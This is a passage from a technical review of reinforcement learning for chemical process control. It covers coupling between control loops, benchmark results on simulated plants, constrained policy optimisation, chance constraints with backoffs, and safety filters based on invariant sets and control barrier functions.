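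The state also grows. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues note that a single distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, which they see as a reason for hierarchical and distributed control. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) trained a neural controller on a 50-state column model and found the size of the state space a key difficulty. The study had to restrict training to the region of normal operation, so the controller never practised starting far outside it.

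The alternative is to give each loop its own agent, a separate learner with its own policy. Each agent then has a small problem, but the plant it controls changes as the others learn. The relative gain measures this change. On the column, once the bottom agent has learned to hold its product, reflux has only about 1/35 of the effect it had at the start for the top agent. In PC-Gym's four tanks, with each pump controlling the tank it feeds directly, the relative gain is about −0.07, so each pump's effect on the level it controls changes sign once the other agent has learned to hold its own level. With the pairing swapped, the effect changes by only about 6%. The choice of pairs therefore matters as much for learning agents as for PI loops.

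Miao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*, call this the moving-target problem. During training, they give each agent's critic the measurements and actions of all the agents, so changes in the others' behaviour no longer look like changes in the plant. In operation, each actor uses only its local measurements. They also penalise the difference between an agent's new policy and its previous one, which keeps the agents from changing too abruptly for one another. They tested the method on games, standard control tasks and a robot arm, not on process plants.

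Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an earlier method with the same penalty, has been applied to process plants. Miao and colleagues report that, in a simulation of a plant making vinyl acetate, its agents ran the process more safely, productively and profitably than a control scheme that specialists had drawn up, and that the method later ran on a real chemical plant for 35 days. This comparison with a human design does not establish whether several agents do better than one central policy.

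Direct comparisons of central and decentralised policies come from other fields. *Fully Decentralized Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Photovoltaics in Distribution Grids* (2020) compared them on a 16-node power network. The central policy had 8,352 parameters and the decentralised one 672, but the central policy performed no better and took four training iterations to reach a threshold that the decentralised one passed in two. Both used a central value function during training. *Exploiting inter-agent coupling information for efficient reinforcement learning of cooperative LQR* (2025) found that, on linear multi-agent systems, methods that used the known pattern of coupling learned fastest when data were scarce. With enough data, central learning performed comparably. Both results favour building known structure into the learner, at least where coupling is sparse. They may not carry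 over to a column, where both inputs strongly affect both outputs.

Independent learning can also converge to a suboptimal controller. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs good data only from the loop it is training, and proves that the algorithm converges even if the loops are coupled. But it converges to the best controller for that loop's own model, which may not be the best for the whole plant.

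Limits shared between loops are a further problem. Suppose two reactors draw on a cooling-water supply of 100 tonnes per hour, and each agent has learned that drawing 60 is safe. If both need 60 at once, the supply falls short even though each agent has kept to its own limit. A fixed allowance of 50 each prevents this but leaves capacity unused when one reactor needs little. Anything more flexible requires communication or a central check. A shared reward gives each agent a reason to avoid the shortage, and *Comparing Approaches to Distributed Control of Fluid Systems based on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) trains its valve and pump agents on a single global reward. But each agent's reward then depends on what all the others did, which makes it harder to learn from.

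### Standard algorithms on the four-tank plant

Bloor and colleagues also trained the same three algorithms on three simulated plants besides the stirred-tank reactor, again for 50,000 steps each, with default settings and a single random seed. The table shows how far each algorithm's median normalised reward fell below the MPC benchmark.

| Plant | Inputs | Setpoints | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
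| Stirred-tank reactor | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Extraction column | 2 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystalliser | 1 | 2 | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four tanks | 2 | 2 | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

All three algorithms did worst on the four tanks. SAC, the best of them, still left a significant lasting error in level 1. Results also varied far more between test runs than they did on the reactor. SAC almost matched the benchmark on the extraction column, so a second input was not enough by itself to cause poor performance. The two plants with two setpoints were harder for SAC and DDPG, but the four plants differ in many other ways.

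*Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) reports measured gains for the simulated four-tank plant that imply a condition number of only about 1.7, so a weak direction cannot explain the four-tank result. The plant has a positive zero, but so does the plant that the MPC benchmark controls. The benchmark's perfect foresight accounts for an unknown part of the gap between the result and the benchmark.

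Much of the rest is probably due to the amount and design of training. Kim and colleagues trained SAC on the same simulator for a million steps, 20 times as many. They also gave the policy the setpoint errors as inputs and changed the setpoints regularly during training. After some early oscillation, their policy tracked both levels, although each still moved the wrong way at first after some setpoint changes. Pump 1 responded mainly to the error in level 2 and pump 2 to the error in level 1, which matches the pairing indicated by the relative gain. At 20 seconds a step, however, a million steps would take about 230 days on a real plant.

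### Tuning with opposing setpoints

Shu and colleagues used the same plant to compare ways of tuning two PI loops. Their benchmark shows how hard the search is even with only four tuning parameters, although it doesn't include reinforcement learning. The setpoints changed in opposite directions halfway through each 400-second run. The cost function is the total tracking error plus 0.75 times the total pump movement.

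| Method | Cost | Runs with cost below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 22.7 | – |
| Each loop tuned separately | 28.6 | – |
| Local search from similar gains in both loops | 28.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Bayesian optimisation, 250 simulated runs | 18.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Differential evolution (a global search), about 360 runs | 13.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Language model given the measured coupling, then local search | 12.0 | 10 of 10 |
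| Virtual reference feedback tuning, then local search | 11.1 | 10 of 10 |

Tuning the loops separately was worse than leaving the pumps alone. On the single-loop reactor, the same procedure came within 4% of the best result found. Local search failed from all ten starting points because a band of poor settings separated them from the good ones. Policy gradient methods also search locally, although over many more parameters, so they may fail in the same way.

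The most successful method, virtual reference feedback tuning, fits the gains by least squares to data from a single experiment. Each pump stepped through eight random levels and held each one long enough for the tanks to nearly settle. The experiment took 383 control steps, and the best fit had a cost of 14.2 before any local search. Holding each level this long on both pumps produced useful data much faster than noise that changes at every control step would have.

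Shu and colleagues also compared four plants and found that tuning became less reliable as the diagonal relative gains moved away from 1. This is weak evidence about coupling, because the trend disappears when the relative gains are those of the pairings the controllers used. The controllers for the four tanks used the swapped pairing, whose relative gain is about 1.06, and the loops of the three-by-three plant had relative gains of 1.04. Both are closer to 1 than the 1.88 of the series of reactors, which was easy to tune.

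No published study appears to vary the strength of coupling while keeping the plant, algorithm and training budget fixed. The four-tank plant could be used for such a study, but changing its valve shares moves the zeros as well as the relative gain, so the experiment would have to adjust the upper tanks' time constants to compensate for the shift in the zeros.

### Difficulties shared with PID and MPC

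Better training cannot remove limits set by the plant. Wafi and Widjiantoro controlled the quadruple tank with two PI loops, and it took ten times as long to settle at the setting with a positive zero. *A note on the control of processes exhibiting input multiplicity* (2022) concludes that control is impossible where the gain matrix is singular. A learned policy with the same inputs could do no better there.

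Data on the weak direction are scarce for MPC too, but engineers can adjust the estimated gains in an MPC model directly. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (2022) flags pairs of inputs and outputs with relative gains above 12 for a debutaniser, a column that removes butane and lighter components from a heavier liquid, and then adjusts the gains. A policy network contains no table of gains to adjust, so an engineer who finds the same error has to correct the simulator or the training data and retrain the policy.

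## Limits written into the training objective

Unlike MPC, a policy network contains no explicit limits, so a limit has to shape the policy during training. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the plant exceeds the limit. Other methods set a budget for violations or move the limit inwards by a safety margin. All these methods act mostly before the policy reaches the plant, rather than correcting its actions in operation, so any guarantees they offer depend on the simulator.

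### Penalties

Engineers write each limit in the form $g_j(x) \le 0$. For an upper limit of 350 K, $g = T - 350$. The penalised reward is

$$r' = r - \sum_j \kappa_j \max\left(0,\, g_j(x)\right)^p$$

where the weight $\kappa_j$ sets the price of exceeding limit $j$, and $p$ is usually 1 or 2.

Suppose each extra kelvin near the limit adds $\rho$ to the reward, perhaps because the reaction runs faster. With $p=2$, small violations incur almost no penalty, so the best policy runs $\rho/(2\kappa)$ kelvin above the limit. With $p=1$, it runs exactly at the limit as long as $\kappa$ is larger than $\rho$.

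This holds only if nothing disturbs the plant. If the temperature varies randomly around its average, raising the average by one kelvin earns $\rho$ and costs $\kappa$ times the probability of being above the limit. With $p=1$, the best average is the one at which

$$P(T > 350) = \rho/\kappa$$

To keep violations to 1% of the time, the weight must be 100 times $\rho$. But $\rho$ depends on product prices, the feed and the state of the plant, and engineers rarely know it in advance.

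A very large penalty weight is a poor default because early in training the policy acts almost at random and receives mostly penalties, so it may learn to avoid the limit by doing nothing useful. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area. The robot ran well but accumulated massive violations with a weight of 1, while with a weight of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

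When there are several limits, their units also affect how much each violation counts. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Orson Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated bioreactor in which nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L and the product below 0.011 times the biomass. In raw units, exceeding the nitrate limit by 1% gives a violation of 8, while exceeding the product limit by 1% gives less than 0.002. With one weight for both, the nitrate violation would count nearly 5,000 times as much, so the paper divides each constraint by its limit.

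Dividing a violation by the limit works for concentrations but is arbitrary for temperatures, because the result depends on the temperature scale. One per cent of a 350 K limit is 3.5 K, but the same limit is about 77 °C, and one per cent of that is less than 0.8 °C. Dividing by the gap between the operating limit and the alarm would avoid the problem.

Because of cross-coupling, an engineer cannot tune the weights one at a time. If colder coolant helps keep the temperature within its limit but pushes a concentration towards its own limit, a higher weight on temperature also changes how often the concentration is out of range.

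### A budget for violations

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the engineer sets a budget for each kind of violation, and the algorithm finds the weights. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d_i$$

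Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $c_i$ is the cost of a violation at one step and $d_i$ is the budget. The cost might be measured in kelvin-hours above 350 K, which a plant engineer can judge more easily than a penalty weight.

Most algorithms solve this problem through its Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\left(J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i\right)$$

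For fixed multipliers, maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. The multipliers are therefore penalty weights, but the algorithm adjusts them. It runs the current policy in the simulator, improves the policy on the penalised reward, and then updates each multiplier:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,(J_{C_i} - d_i)\right)$$

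Suppose the budget is 0.5 kelvin-hours, the policy uses 2, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The multiplier then rises by 0.15. It keeps rising while the policy exceeds the budget, and falls if the policy uses less than the budget.

PPO-Lagrangian is a widely used version. It improves the policy with PPO, which limits how much each update changes the action probabilities, and it usually trains a second critic to predict the cost.

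The multiplier sums past errors, so it can respond late and overshoot, like the integral term of a PID controller. In tests by Achiam and colleagues, a similar Lagrangian method usually produced a final policy that met its constraint, but the constrained quantity often went above or below its limit during training. The four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and the constrained quantity then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

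These spikes would matter if the policy were learning on a live plant, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to its budget. Each update solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

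The advantage $A$ is the extra reward expected from an action compared with the current policy's usual behaviour in that state, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. The last condition limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones. The limit is needed because the algorithm estimates both expectations from states the old policy visited. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, these estimates match the true values only to first order.

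Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's expected cost exceeds the budget by no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. For a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each violation costs 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon_C$ exceeds about 0.07.

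In experiments on simulated robots, CPO did better than this bound suggests. It held the cost close to the budget, and almost exactly on it in the two simplest tasks. However, the practical algorithm approximates the optimisation and estimates costs from samples, so it can produce a policy that exceeds the budget. It then takes recovery steps that only reduce cost, but *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that these may not always work well in practice. The bound also applies only to the environment in which the policy trains, so training in a simulator provides no guarantee for the plant.

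### What an expected-cost limit permits

Suppose a reactor may average up to 0.5 kelvin-hours above 350 K per day. A policy that runs 0.5 K above 350 K for one hour every day meets this limit. So does a policy that stays below 350 K for 23 days and then runs 12 K above it for one hour on the 24th, because 12 kelvin-hours over 24 days also averages 0.5 per day. The two policies may be equally acceptable for a product that mixes in a tank, but the second may cause a runaway in an exothermic reactor.

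Squaring the excess temperature would make the single excursion count 24 times as much as the daily ones combined, but a policy could still stay within the budget if such excursions were rare enough. Setting the budget to zero does not solve the problem either, because the multiplier never stops rising if disturbances can occasionally push any policy over the limit.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues object that meeting a constraint in expectation means, very loosely speaking, violating it half the time. This is true of a limit on the average temperature, since a reactor that averages exactly 350 K with symmetrical variation spends half its time above 350 K. A budget for kelvin-hours above the limit is stricter, because cool periods cannot offset hot ones. With normally distributed variation and a standard deviation of 1.2 K, an average of 350 K would use 11.5 kelvin-hours a day, 23 times the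 budget in the example. To meet the budget, the average would have to fall to about 347.9 K, and the reactor would then be above 350 K about 4% of the time.

Discounting weakens the limit further on a plant that runs continuously. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 25 seconds per step, a violation 3.2 hours into a run counts 1% as much as one at the start. *ACPO* (2023) extends the trust-region approach to long-run average costs, which fit a daily allowance better, and proves similar worst-case bounds.

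The best policy for a CMDP may also have to choose actions at random. Suppose one way of running the plant causes no violations and a more productive way causes 2 kelvin-hours of violation a day. If the budget is 0.5 kelvin-hours a day, the best policy may be to choose the productive way a quarter of the time. Engineers usually want predictable control, so they would deploy only the most likely action, but this changes the expected violation that the algorithm was limiting.

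A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can express the probability of a violation as an expected undiscounted cost by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation in a run and ending the run there. But this cost gives the learner little information. At a 1% violation rate, 99 runs in 100 have zero cost, whether the temperature stayed 10 K or 0.1 K below the limit.

### Chance constraints and backoffs

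A chance constraint sets the required probability directly, for example $P(T \le 350) \ge 0.99$. The usual way to meet it is to train the policy against a tighter limit. The difference between the two limits is called the backoff.

If the temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 K, 99% of values lie below a point 2.8 K (2.33 standard deviations) above the average. The average, and hence the setpoint, must be no higher than about 347.2 K.

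The difficulty is that the standard deviation depends on the policy. A policy that responds strongly to disturbances may hold the temperature within a narrower range than a cautious one, or it may overshoot and widen the range. Changing the limit changes the policy, which changes the spread and hence the backoff it needs. Petsagkourakis and colleagues handle this with a loop:

1. Train a policy with no backoff.
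2. Simulate many runs, each with randomly drawn disturbances, initial conditions and model parameters.
3. For each limit and time step, set an initial backoff equal to the gap between the average of $g$ and a high percentile of it.
4. Add the backoffs to the limits in the penalty and retrain, starting from the previous policy.
5. Simulate again, count the runs that stay within the original limits, and scale the backoffs up or down.

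The last two steps repeat until the share of acceptable runs is close to the target. The algorithm uses one scaling factor for each limit and chooses the factors by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. In the paper's tests, this took no more than 13 iterations.

Taking the percentile from simulated runs avoids assuming a normal distribution. But the backoff is valid only for the simulated conditions. If a new operating regime doubled the standard deviation to 2.4 K, a 2.8 K backoff would keep the temperature within its limit only 88% of the time.

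### Many limits and many time steps

In their survey, Bloor and colleagues write the control problem with a separate chance constraint for each time step, which covers all the variables at that step. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use a joint chance constraint, in which one probability covers every variable at every step of the run.

Boole's inequality offers a simple way to meet such a joint constraint. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

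$$P\left(\bigcup_i Z_i\right) \le \sum_i P(Z_i)$$

A 60-step run with an upper and a lower temperature limit has 120 possible violations. The probability of any violation stays below 1% if each one has a probability below 0.0083%, which is 1/120 of 1%.

The result depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about the distribution. The Cantelli inequality holds for any distribution with finite variance and gives a backoff of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations for a violation probability $p$. The table shows both approaches applied to the 350 K limit, with a standard deviation of 1.2 K.

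| Requirement | Assumed distribution | Backoff | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% at one step | Normal | 2.8 K | 347.2 K |
| 99% over 120 possible violations | Normal | 4.5 K | 345.5 K |
| 99% at one step | Any | 11.9 K | 338.1 K |
| 99% over 120 possible violations | Any | 131 K | 219 K |

Boole's inequality makes the backoff only slightly larger than necessary if the violations are independent, but needlessly large when they cluster, as they usually do in a process plant. In the extreme case, where the temperature error stays constant throughout a run, a 2.8 K backoff would be enough for the upper limit.

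Backoffs can also leave no room to operate. The PC-Gym reactor has a temperature band of 321 to 327 K. With a standard deviation of 1.2 K, a 2.8 K backoff at each end would leave a window only 0.4 K wide, and 4.5 K backoffs would eliminate it.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues avoid Boole's inequality by reducing each simulated run to one number, the largest value of any constraint at any step:

$$C = \max_{j,t}\; g_j(x_t)$$

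A run is acceptable if $C \le 0$, and the share of acceptable runs directly estimates the joint probability, including any overlap. A standard formula for binomial proportions gives a lower confidence bound on the true probability. To be 99% confident that the true probability is at least 99%, the engineer can accept at most two runs with a violation out of 1,000.

This guarantee comes from the test rather than the training, so the same 1,000 runs would give the same guarantee for a PI controller or MPC. Strictly, the guarantee requires fresh runs, because the search has already used earlier runs to select a policy that appears to meet the target.

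### Backoffs on simulated reactors

Petsagkourakis and colleagues used a bioreactor that grows cyanobacteria to make phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The policy sets the light intensity and the nitrate feed 12 times per batch. In their first test they knew the equations, but three parameters were uncertain by about 10%. In the second they treated the equations as unknown and fitted a Gaussian process to eight simulated batches. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with every prediction, and the standard deviation is larger where data are scarce.

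Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, took a different approach to the same plant. For each limit they trained a network to predict the worst value still to come in the batch:

$$\hat g_{j,t} = \max_{t' \ge t}\; g_{j,t'}$$

These predictors matter when an action has delayed effects. Feeding a reactor too quickly may cause no violation now but leave so much unreacted material that cooling cannot keep up later. At each step, the controller searches for the action with the highest predicted reward among those that keep every predicted worst value, plus a backoff, below zero. The backoff is needed because the same action can lead to different outcomes, which a single prediction cannot cover. Pan and colleagues adjusted the backoffs with Broyden's method, a standard technique for solving equations without calculating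 derivatives.

Another test used a semi-batch reactor in which A turns into B, releasing heat, and B turns into C. The controller sets the feed rate of A and the temperature of the cooling jacket. The temperature in the reactor must stay below 420 K and the volume of its contents below 800 litres.

| Plant | Method | Required share of runs within limits | Without backoff | With backoff | Change in product |
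|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioreactor | Chance-constrained policy, known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | −2% |
| Bioreactor | Chance-constrained policy, Gaussian process | 95% | 24% | 97% | −11% |
| Bioreactor | Learned predictors | 99% | 18% | 99% | −2% |
| Semi-batch reactor | Learned predictors | 90% | 56% | 91% | −22% |

Without backoffs, the policies learned to run right at the limits, and about half the runs or more crossed them. Part of the product lost with backoffs could only be made by breaking the limits, so the last column overstates the loss caused by the backoffs.

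The semi-batch result would not be acceptable as a safety standard. Pan and colleagues describe 420 K as a safety limit, but about one batch in eleven violated a limit. The constraint also applies only at the control steps, which are 24 minutes apart, so a temperature peak between steps would not count as a violation.

Pan and colleagues also compared their method with nonlinear MPC, which violated a limit in 53% of the bioreactor runs and 66% of the semi-batch runs. Their MPC used the nominal parameter values and had no backoff, so it too ran at the limits. The results show the value of a backoff, but not that reinforcement learning handles limits better than MPC. A fair comparison would give both controllers the same margins. The learned controller chose its actions faster, in 0.03 seconds compared with 0.4, but both times are negligible when decisions are 24 minutes apart.

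In all four tests, the guarantee covers the simulated plant with the assumed distribution of parameters and disturbances. If the real plant behaves differently, the stated probability no longer applies.

### Allowing for errors in the model

In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021), Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues tried to include some of this model error in the backoff. They simulated a process in which microalgae produce lutein, a yellow pigment, and fitted Gaussian processes to data from 32 batches. The policy then trained only on the fitted model. Each training run drew one version of the plant that could have produced the data and used it throughout, so the policy trained on a range of such plants.

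The reward includes two penalties:

$$r' = r - \sum_i \zeta_i\, \sigma_i^2 - \kappa\,\left\|\max(0,\; g + \varepsilon)\right\|$$

The first discourages the policy from entering regions where the model's predictions have a large variance $\sigma_i^2$. Otherwise the policy might exploit errors in the model to earn rewards it would not get on the real plant. The second penalises violations of limits tightened by the backoffs $\varepsilon$.

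Mowbray and colleagues required a 99.9% probability of keeping all three limits throughout a batch. They used Boole's inequality to divide the remaining 0.1% among the limits, and the Cantelli inequality to calculate the backoffs. The resulting backoffs are about 55 standard deviations, which would make control impractical, so they multiplied each one by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen by Bayesian optimisation. The Cantelli guarantee no longer holds for the scaled backoffs, so the evidence for safety comes from simulated runs, as it does for Petsagkourakis and colleagues.

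The policy was tested on the original equations, which stood in for the real plant, with about 5% uncertainty in the parameters. All 500 runs stayed within the limits. This is a stronger test than one on the training model, but 500 runs are too few to confirm a 99.9% target. They show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of staying within the limits is at least about 99.1%. Confirming 99.9% at the same confidence would take about 4,600 runs without a violation.

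A schedule optimised in advance for the nominal parameters scored about 9% higher on the production objective but stayed within all the limits in only 5% to 7% of runs. Nonlinear MPC did so in 15% of runs and scored lower than the policy, because it often failed to find a feasible solution. Neither alternative allowed for uncertainty, but Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced forms of MPC do.

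The policy's actions hardly varied from one run to the next. Mowbray and colleagues interpret this as robustness, though they warn that performance would probably deteriorate if a batch started from conditions outside the range used in training. The small variation also suggests that the policy made little use of its measurements, so a fixed schedule with the same margins might have performed almost as well.

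### Penalties for instability

Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, added penalties based on stability rather than operating limits. A Lyapunov function resembles the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. It is positive everywhere except at the target, where it is zero, and it falls as the system moves. If an engineer can find such a function, the system must settle at the target.

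The candidate Lyapunov function is the negative of the critic's value function, $L = -V$. During training, one penalty applies if $V$ becomes positive and another if $V$ falls from one time step to the next. In tests of four algorithms on the PC-Gym reactor, the controller had to move the temperature to a new setpoint, such as 340 K. Over 20 test runs with increasing measurement noise, the penalties reduced overshoot and generally raised the total reward.

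They do not prove that the reactor is stable. The reward is minus the squared error, so the exact value function can never be positive. Without discounting or disturbances, it also cannot fall along a run, because

$$V(s_{t+1}) = V(s_t) - r_t \ge V(s_t)$$

Under those conditions, the penalties can only correct errors in the critic's estimates. This may well help training, but a network can satisfy both conditions on its training data even if the plant is unstable.

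In the published formulas for three of the algorithms, the "previous" value in the second penalty is the critic's estimate for the same data before its latest weight update, so the term measures how the critic changes during training rather than how the reactor changes over time. The signs in the PPO formula are the reverse of those in the description. The stabilised versions also had two extra weights to tune, which may account for some of their advantage.

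Torraca Neto and colleagues state that their method aims at stability, not at keeping variables within bounds. A reactor that reliably settles at 340 K can still exceed a temperature limit before it settles, and they do not report how often limits were violated.

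## Correcting unsafe actions before they reach the plant

A policy trained with penalties or backoffs can still propose a dangerous action, particularly in a state that was rare in training. A safety filter is a separate module between the policy and the valves that checks each proposed action and changes only those that would lead to a violation. Engineers can tighten a limit in the filter without retraining the policy, much as they can in MPC. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early filter of this kind, with data-centre cooling and robots in mind.

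### The smallest correction

At each control step the filter solves

$$u = \arg\min_{v\,\in\,\mathcal U}\; \|v-u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in \mathcal P(x)$$

where $u_\pi$ is the policy's proposal, $\mathcal U$ is the range that the valves allow, and $\mathcal P(x)$ is the set of actions permitted in the current state $x$. If the proposal is already permitted, it passes through unchanged.

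With a single linear limit, $a^{\mathsf T}v \le b$, and enough valve range, the answer is a formula:

$$u = u_\pi - \frac{\max(0,\; a^{\mathsf T}u_\pi - b)}{\|a\|^2}\; a$$

The correction moves the valves in the direction that changes the limited variable most per unit of movement. Dalal and colleagues used a formula like this, which assumes that at most one limit is active at a time, a risky assumption in a plant with strong cross-coupling.

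In the distillation column, correcting one product's composition also changes the other's. Let one unit of flow be 0.001 kmol/min and one unit of composition be 0.1 percentage points, so that the gain matrix keeps its values. The policy proposes one unit more reflux and no change in boilup, written (1, 0). The light fraction would eventually rise by 0.878 in the top product and 1.082 in the bottom product. If the top composition may rise by at most 0.5, the smallest correction reduces the reflux increase and adds some boilup. This meets the limit exactly, but it also reduces the rise in the bottom composition from 1.08 to 0.61, although no limit required this.

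| | Reflux | Boilup | Top change | Bottom change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's proposal | 1 | 0 | 0.878 | 1.082 |
| Smallest correction | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.500 | 0.61 |
| Same correction, flows 20% off | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Correction with a margin for those errors | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Weighting boilup changes more or less heavily in the distance barely helps protect the bottom product. If both moves stay within one unit of zero and the top change is exactly 0.5, the bottom change always lies between 0.60 and 0.65, because the moves can then vary only in the column's weak direction.

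The last two rows of the table use the flow errors from Skogestad and Morari's study, with reflux moving 20% more than requested and boilup 20% less. The top composition then overshoots its limit by about a third, even though the filter's arithmetic was correct. If the filter allows for these errors in advance, the top composition stays within its limit, but the bottom product changes even less. If the flows turn out to be accurate, the top composition rises by only 0.35.

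### Limits that cannot all be met

Suppose the bottom composition must also rise by at least 0.9. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, and the original proposal already meets the new one. The closest action that meets both is about (−8.4, −9.1), a large cut in both flows. If each flow can change by only one unit in either direction, the filter has no feasible action, because the bottom composition can rise by at most 0.65 with the top change held to 0.5.

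Two separate filters, one for each product, would not reveal the conflict. The top filter would reduce the reflux and violate the bottom requirement, and the bottom filter would restore the reflux. The result would depend on which filter ran last.

The usual remedy is a slack variable, which lets the filter violate a limit but penalises the violation. For the bottom product, the requirement becomes $y_2 \ge 0.9 - s$ with $s \ge 0$, and the filter adds $\rho s^2$ to the squared distance it minimises. The optimisation then has a solution, but the result depends on the weight $\rho$. With $\rho = 1$, the filter effectively ignores the bottom requirement and leaves the change at 0.61. With $\rho$ above about 300, it cuts boilup by the full unit and turns the policy's increase in reflux into a decrease of 0.41, yet the bottom change rises only from 0.61 to 0.65. A heavy penalty on slack therefore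 has the same weakness as inverting the gain matrix, since it produces large moves in the weak direction for very little benefit.

Slack also turns a hard limit into a soft one, which suits a purity specification but not a limit that protects the vessel. If a hard limit cannot be met, the filter needs a backup action, such as full cooling, a switch to the conventional control loops or a feed cut. The backup has to work from the plant's current state. Full cooling, for example, may come too late to stop a reactor that is already running away.

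### Control invariant sets

A better filter acts before the plant reaches a state with no way out. A control invariant set $R$ is a set of states, all within the limits, in which some available action always keeps the plant in the set:

$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ there is a } u \in \mathcal U \text{ with } f(x,u) \in R$$

The filter permits only actions whose predicted next state lies in $R$. If the plant starts in $R$ and the model is exact, a permitted action exists at every later step. The designer computes $R$ using all the limits and valve ranges together, which also rules out conflicts like the one in the column.

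*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a simulated stirred-tank reactor with an exothermic reaction. The reactor temperature must stay between 345 and 355 K, and the policy can set the coolant temperature anywhere from 285 to 315 K. The largest invariant set covers the whole reactor temperature range but only part of the concentration range.

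This follows from their equations. With the reactor at 355 K and the coolant at its coldest, cooling and cold feed together lower the temperature by 151 K per minute, while the reaction raises it by 297 K per minute for each mol/L of reactant. Above about 0.51 mol/L, the temperature will therefore pass the limit whatever the controller does. Even at 350 K and 0.8 mol/L, where every variable is within its limits and the temperature is mid-range, the reactor will pass 355 K in about seven seconds with the coldest coolant.

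A temperature sensor alone cannot distinguish this state from a safe one. The filter also needs a measured or estimated concentration. An analyser with a ten-minute delay would be useless here without a good estimator.

Disturbances shrink the set further. For each state in a robust control invariant set, there must be one action that keeps the plant inside the set for every disturbance within a stated bound. Bo and colleagues allowed additive disturbances of up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K. The guarantee does not cover larger disturbances, and feed temperatures in real plants can easily move by more than 2 K.

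Computing the set is the main obstacle. This reactor has two states, but *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a general method for nonlinear systems, typically becomes intractable at around six. Methods for linear systems scale much better, but a linear model of an exothermic reactor is accurate only near one operating point.

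### Control barrier functions

An invariant set gives a yes-or-no answer, so a filter based on it does nothing until the next step would leave the set, and then may have to intervene abruptly. A control barrier function $h(x)$ also measures how much margin remains. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. A common discrete-time rule limits how quickly the margin can shrink:

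$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-s)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < s \le 1$$

With $s = 1$, the filter only prevents the plant from crossing the boundary. A smaller $s$ makes it intervene earlier and more gently.

A barrier function is valid only if a suitable action exists everywhere in the safe set, so finding a valid function is about as hard as finding an invariant set. The distance to a limit does not always meet this condition. In Bo and colleagues' reactor, $h = 355 - T$ is positive at 350 K and 0.8 mol/L, but by the second six-second step no coolant temperature would satisfy the inequality.

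Wabersich and colleagues, who work at Bosch, therefore build the barrier function from a convex invariant set that the engineer already has. They measure how far the set $\Omega$ would have to shrink or grow for the current state to lie on its boundary:

$$\gamma_\Omega(x) = \inf\{\gamma \ge 0 : x \in \gamma\,\Omega\}, \qquad h(x) = 1-\gamma_\Omega(x)$$

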